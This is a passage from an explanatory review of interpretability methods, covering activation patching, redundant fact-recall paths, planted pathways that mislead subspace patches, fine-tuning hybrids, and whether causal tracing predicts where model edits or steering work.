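"Non-contiguous" describes Qwen much better than Llama, because two thirds of Llama's first paths skip nothing. The evidence for redundancy is strong in both models, and there is probably more redundancy than the search found, because it tried only a fraction of the possible combinations. For about a third of the prompts, joining the start of one path to the end of the other gave another working path. It is unclear whether the models use the second paths in ordinary runs or only when an intervention forces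 them to.

This is a problem for sweeps that patch one layer's output at a time. Noising a layer may do nothing because another path supplies the fact, and denoising it may do nothing because the fact also needs five other layers. Patching the whole residual stream avoids part of the problem, since the vector contains everything that earlier layers wrote, but the patch can still come too late. Copying the finished state at the name into all later layers, while leaving Bill Gates's states in the earlier ones, failed to produce the right answer in 44.5% of cases in Llama and 56.1% in Qwen. Further tests indicated that in at least half of the first paths, later positions had to read the name before the path was complete.

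The same could happen with an operator. If the model copies information from the times sign to the second number at layer 4 and to "=" at layer 13, a patch at the sign after layer 8 changes only what is copied to "=". The model then works with a mixture of "plus" and "times". If the effect is weak at every layer of the sweep, the model would seem to hardly use the operator. A positive control, like Quirke's, can help show whether the sweep would have detected an operator that the model does use.

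### Mixtures that no prompt produces

A successful patch can also mislead, if the model produces the answer by a mechanism it doesn't normally use. The donor's vector and the recipient's other activations are each normal, but no ordinary prompt gives the later layers this combination. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* finds that many kinds of intervention take models outside their natural states.

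*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* tests this by planting extra pathways in GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways are inactive on every test prompt and switch on only when an intervention pushes the later layers outside their usual range. Turning them off again shows exactly which successful interventions depended on them. On a task about "he" and "she", 81–100% of the successes of trained subspace patches (DAS) came mainly through the planted pathways, except when the pathways were of a kind designed to be harder to detect.

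In the study, the patched states from successes with the wrong mechanism tended to lie closer to natural states than those from genuine successes, so a large distance from natural states was not a reliable sign of the wrong mechanism. On the same task, two common distance measures had AUROC scores between 0.21 and 0.46 for detecting these cases, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect detection.

Planted pathways show that the problem is possible but don't show how common it is. In the unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. In the unmodified Qwen model, about 30% of successes on a grammar task did, but only for subspace patches that the researchers had barred from using the directions most likely to be genuine. The check can also miss unusual combinations of neurons that are each within their normal range. The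 problem is a serious concern for trained subspaces, as with the subspace illusion, and a smaller one for whole-vector patches, which are not trained to produce the answer.

### When a patch does more than the whole difference

A run that combines activations from two sources can also behave in a way that neither source does. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, copied activations between a base model and the same model after supervised fine-tuning, which is training on example conversations. Both models read the same prompt, so any difference between their states came from the training.

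In one task, the models judged whether a person or an AI wrote a German textbook summary. The score, $d'$, is 0 if a model's answers separate the two kinds of text no better than chance, and negative if they rank them the wrong way round. The base version of Apertus, an open Swiss model with 32 layers, scored 0.43 and the fine-tuned version scored −0.04. When the base model received the fine-tuned model's states after layer 12, at the positions following the text, it scored −0.48. The patch moved the score by 0.91, almost twice the difference between the two models. In a related test, a hybrid with only its first layer from the fine-tuned model scored 0.73, better than either original model.

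The mixture has an effect of its own, so the 194% can't be read as the share of the change that the patched positions carry. Laubrock ran a control on factual statements, where hybrids stayed within or close to the range of the two models. But the models did well on those statements, while their scores on the summaries were near chance, where a small disturbance can reorder the texts. Laubrock acknowledges that a near-chance task unaffected by the training would have been a better control. In operator experiments, a normalised recovery well above 1 is suspect for the same reason.

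The study also shows how much depends on which layers one tests. A second task used negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Fine-tuning greatly improved the answers of OLMo 2 7B, and Laubrock first patched at layers 8 and 16 to find where the improvement lay. At layer 16, the positions after the statement seemed to hold all of it, and the statement itself only some. A later sweep over 12 layers gave a different picture. The table shows how much of the improvement each patch transferred to the base model:

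| Layer | States at the statement | States after the statement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 36% |
| 12 | 82% | 37% |
| 14 | 67% | 52% |
| 16 | 33% | 97% |

Patching the statement's own states at layer 12 transferred most of the improvement, a peak that did not show up at the two original layers. From layer 12 onward, the shares add up to more than 100%, so they can't be separate portions of one quantity. Part of the improvement seems to be available from either place, as in an OR circuit.

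The reverse patches were harder to interpret in Apertus. Its fine-tuned version ordered every pair of statements correctly, so a patch could do some damage without lowering the score. Noising has the same problem when a model answers "6 × 2 =" with near certainty, at least if the researcher counts only right answers.

Given these complications, a single patch doesn't prove much. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, calls for several results together: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect holds on new examples. For an operator at "=", the first two results would be that inserting "times" there makes the model multiply and removing it stops the model from multiplying.

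### Does the location predict where to intervene?

The layer where a layer curve peaks may not be the best place to change a model's behaviour. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) used causal tracing to locate 652 facts that GPT-J knew, then edited each fact with ROME, a method that changes one MLP's weights so that the model gives a chosen false answer. If tracing finds the right place, edits should work best at layers with large tracing effects. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default, and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

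ROME's average success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variance to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and goals, such as erasing a fact, and tracing still never explained more than an additional 3.2 percentage points of the variance in success. It helped most when the task was to make the model answer correctly despite noise on the subject, which is the situation causal tracing itself creates.

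They conclude that tracing shows where the model's states carry a fact, not where a change to the weights would best alter it. Hochman and colleagues suggest a more specific reason: if a fact needs several processing steps, an edit can succeed at any necessary step, wherever the knowledge is stored. This explanation fits their paths well, but they ran no edits to test it.

For operators, the gap is narrower in one respect, because a cross-prompt patch is already an intervention and its curve shows where that intervention works. A steering vector or a change to the weights may still work best at a different layer.

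Agarwal and colleagues provide the closest test, since their signs are at least related to operators. According to the logit lens, 70–100% of the wrong signs were decided in the last quarter of the network, in every combination of model and task. They then subtracted a "minus" direction at a few late layers, which flipped 4% to 93% of the wrongly written minus signs on new problems. Phi-4 had among the highest shares of late decisions (97% and 100%), but the subtraction flipped only about 4% of its minus signs on either task.

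A late location therefore doesn't guarantee that steering will work. The study can't show much about how location and steering success correlate, though, because all ten combinations scored high on a rather coarse measure of location. Phi-4's large margins and the spread of its sign over about 15 layers explain its resistance to steering more convincingly than the study's suggestion that layers resist steering when they amplify an already chosen sign. Llama's layers amplify the sign in this way, yet Llama steered well. Where steering worked, it removed correct minus signs as well as wrong ones, including 95% of Llama's correct ones on determinants, so the direction seems to represent the minus sign itself rather than a mistake.

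Other recent results are mixed. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) trained models to avoid mistakes that human overseers had corrected. It compared training all layers with training only those that localisation had identified. In a Qwen model, training only the identified layers worked nearly as well, with 3.3 million trainable parameters instead of 15 million, but the results varied across five model families.

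*Predictive Memory Localization* (2026) tried to forecast the outcome of steering individual facts. The model's response to a weak trial intervention helped most, and forecasts that used it reached an AUROC of 0.80–0.83 in three models. Localisation added little. A researcher who wants to steer an operator could run a similar trial by adding a small part of the difference between "times" and "plus" at each layer and checking where 12 starts to become more likely relative to 8.
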